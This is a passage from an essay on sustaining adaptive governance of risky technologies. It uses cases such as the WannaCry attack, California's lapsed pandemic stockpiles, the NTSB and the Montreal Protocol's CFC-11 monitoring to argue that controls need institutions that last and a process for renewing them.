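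Defenders can also have a remedy but apply it too slowly. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been using for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's method in April. In May, almost two months after the fix was released, criminals used the method in the WannaCry attack, which disabled more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result.

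Preparations also decay when no emergency occurs. After 2006 California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and emergency supplies, including 50 million respirators and 2,400 ventilators. The state stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011, which saved less than $6 million a year, and the supplies were gone when COVID-19 arrived. McCray and colleagues describe a milder case in nutrition science. American experts used to revise recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals about every five years, but after regular funding ended they did so only when they could find sponsors.

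If officials can easily correct a rule, they can also easily weaken it. Several changes to the American rules on AI chips, for example, suited Nvidia better than the rules they replaced. McCray and colleagues suspect that regulated companies often prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing, and that campaigners fear companies would win if the argument reopened. Both groups have reason to worry, because a review allows new lobbying as well as new evidence.

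### Who keeps making the decisions

Adaptive control still requires lasting institutions. Somebody has to notice that a rule is out of date, pay for the research and change the rule, and somebody has to do the same thirty years later. If no institution can survive that long, an endless series of small measures is no more realistic than a permanent solution. Genus and Stirling find this gap in Collingridge's own work, which describes the qualities of a good decision in detail but gives little guidance on how to organise the people who would make it.

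An adaptive system can tolerate a fair number of mistakes if someone remains able to correct them and each lapse carries only a modest risk. Suppose governments must renew a control every five years and succeed 95% of the time. Their chance of renewing it twenty times in a row, enough for a century, is only 36%. But if each lapse lasts until the next renewal and carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, with no danger at other times, the chance of a century without catastrophe is about 95%. If nobody restores the control after its first lapse, that chance falls to about 72%. The risk from a lapse would not be modest for a technology that could destroy civilisation in its first year without controls.

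The institution also needs less power than a world government. In all five of the programmes that McCray and colleagues selected, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who set the rules. The clearest example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused officials of resisting its advice. The board cannot order changes to aircraft, but the relevant authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Congress had to impose this arrangement because agencies rarely volunteer to have their decisions regularly corrected.

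Many of the other tasks do not depend on one institution. Toner points out that companies, local governments and individuals can all strengthen defences without waiting for an international agreement. If one software company neglects its repairs, others can continue theirs. But some work is hard to divide. The nuclear inspectorate needs a single set of accounts and legal access to foreign sites, and DNA companies need a trusted, up-to-date list of dangerous sequences. If the inspectorate or the organisation maintaining the list deteriorates, the measures that depend on it will too.

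The Montreal Protocol shows what continued monitoring can achieve. In 2018, eight years after the worldwide ban on producing CFC-11 took full effect, scientists measuring the gas in the air reported that somebody was making it again. They traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply within about a year. The scientists could detect the new production only because governments had kept paying for air measurements long after the problem seemed solved.
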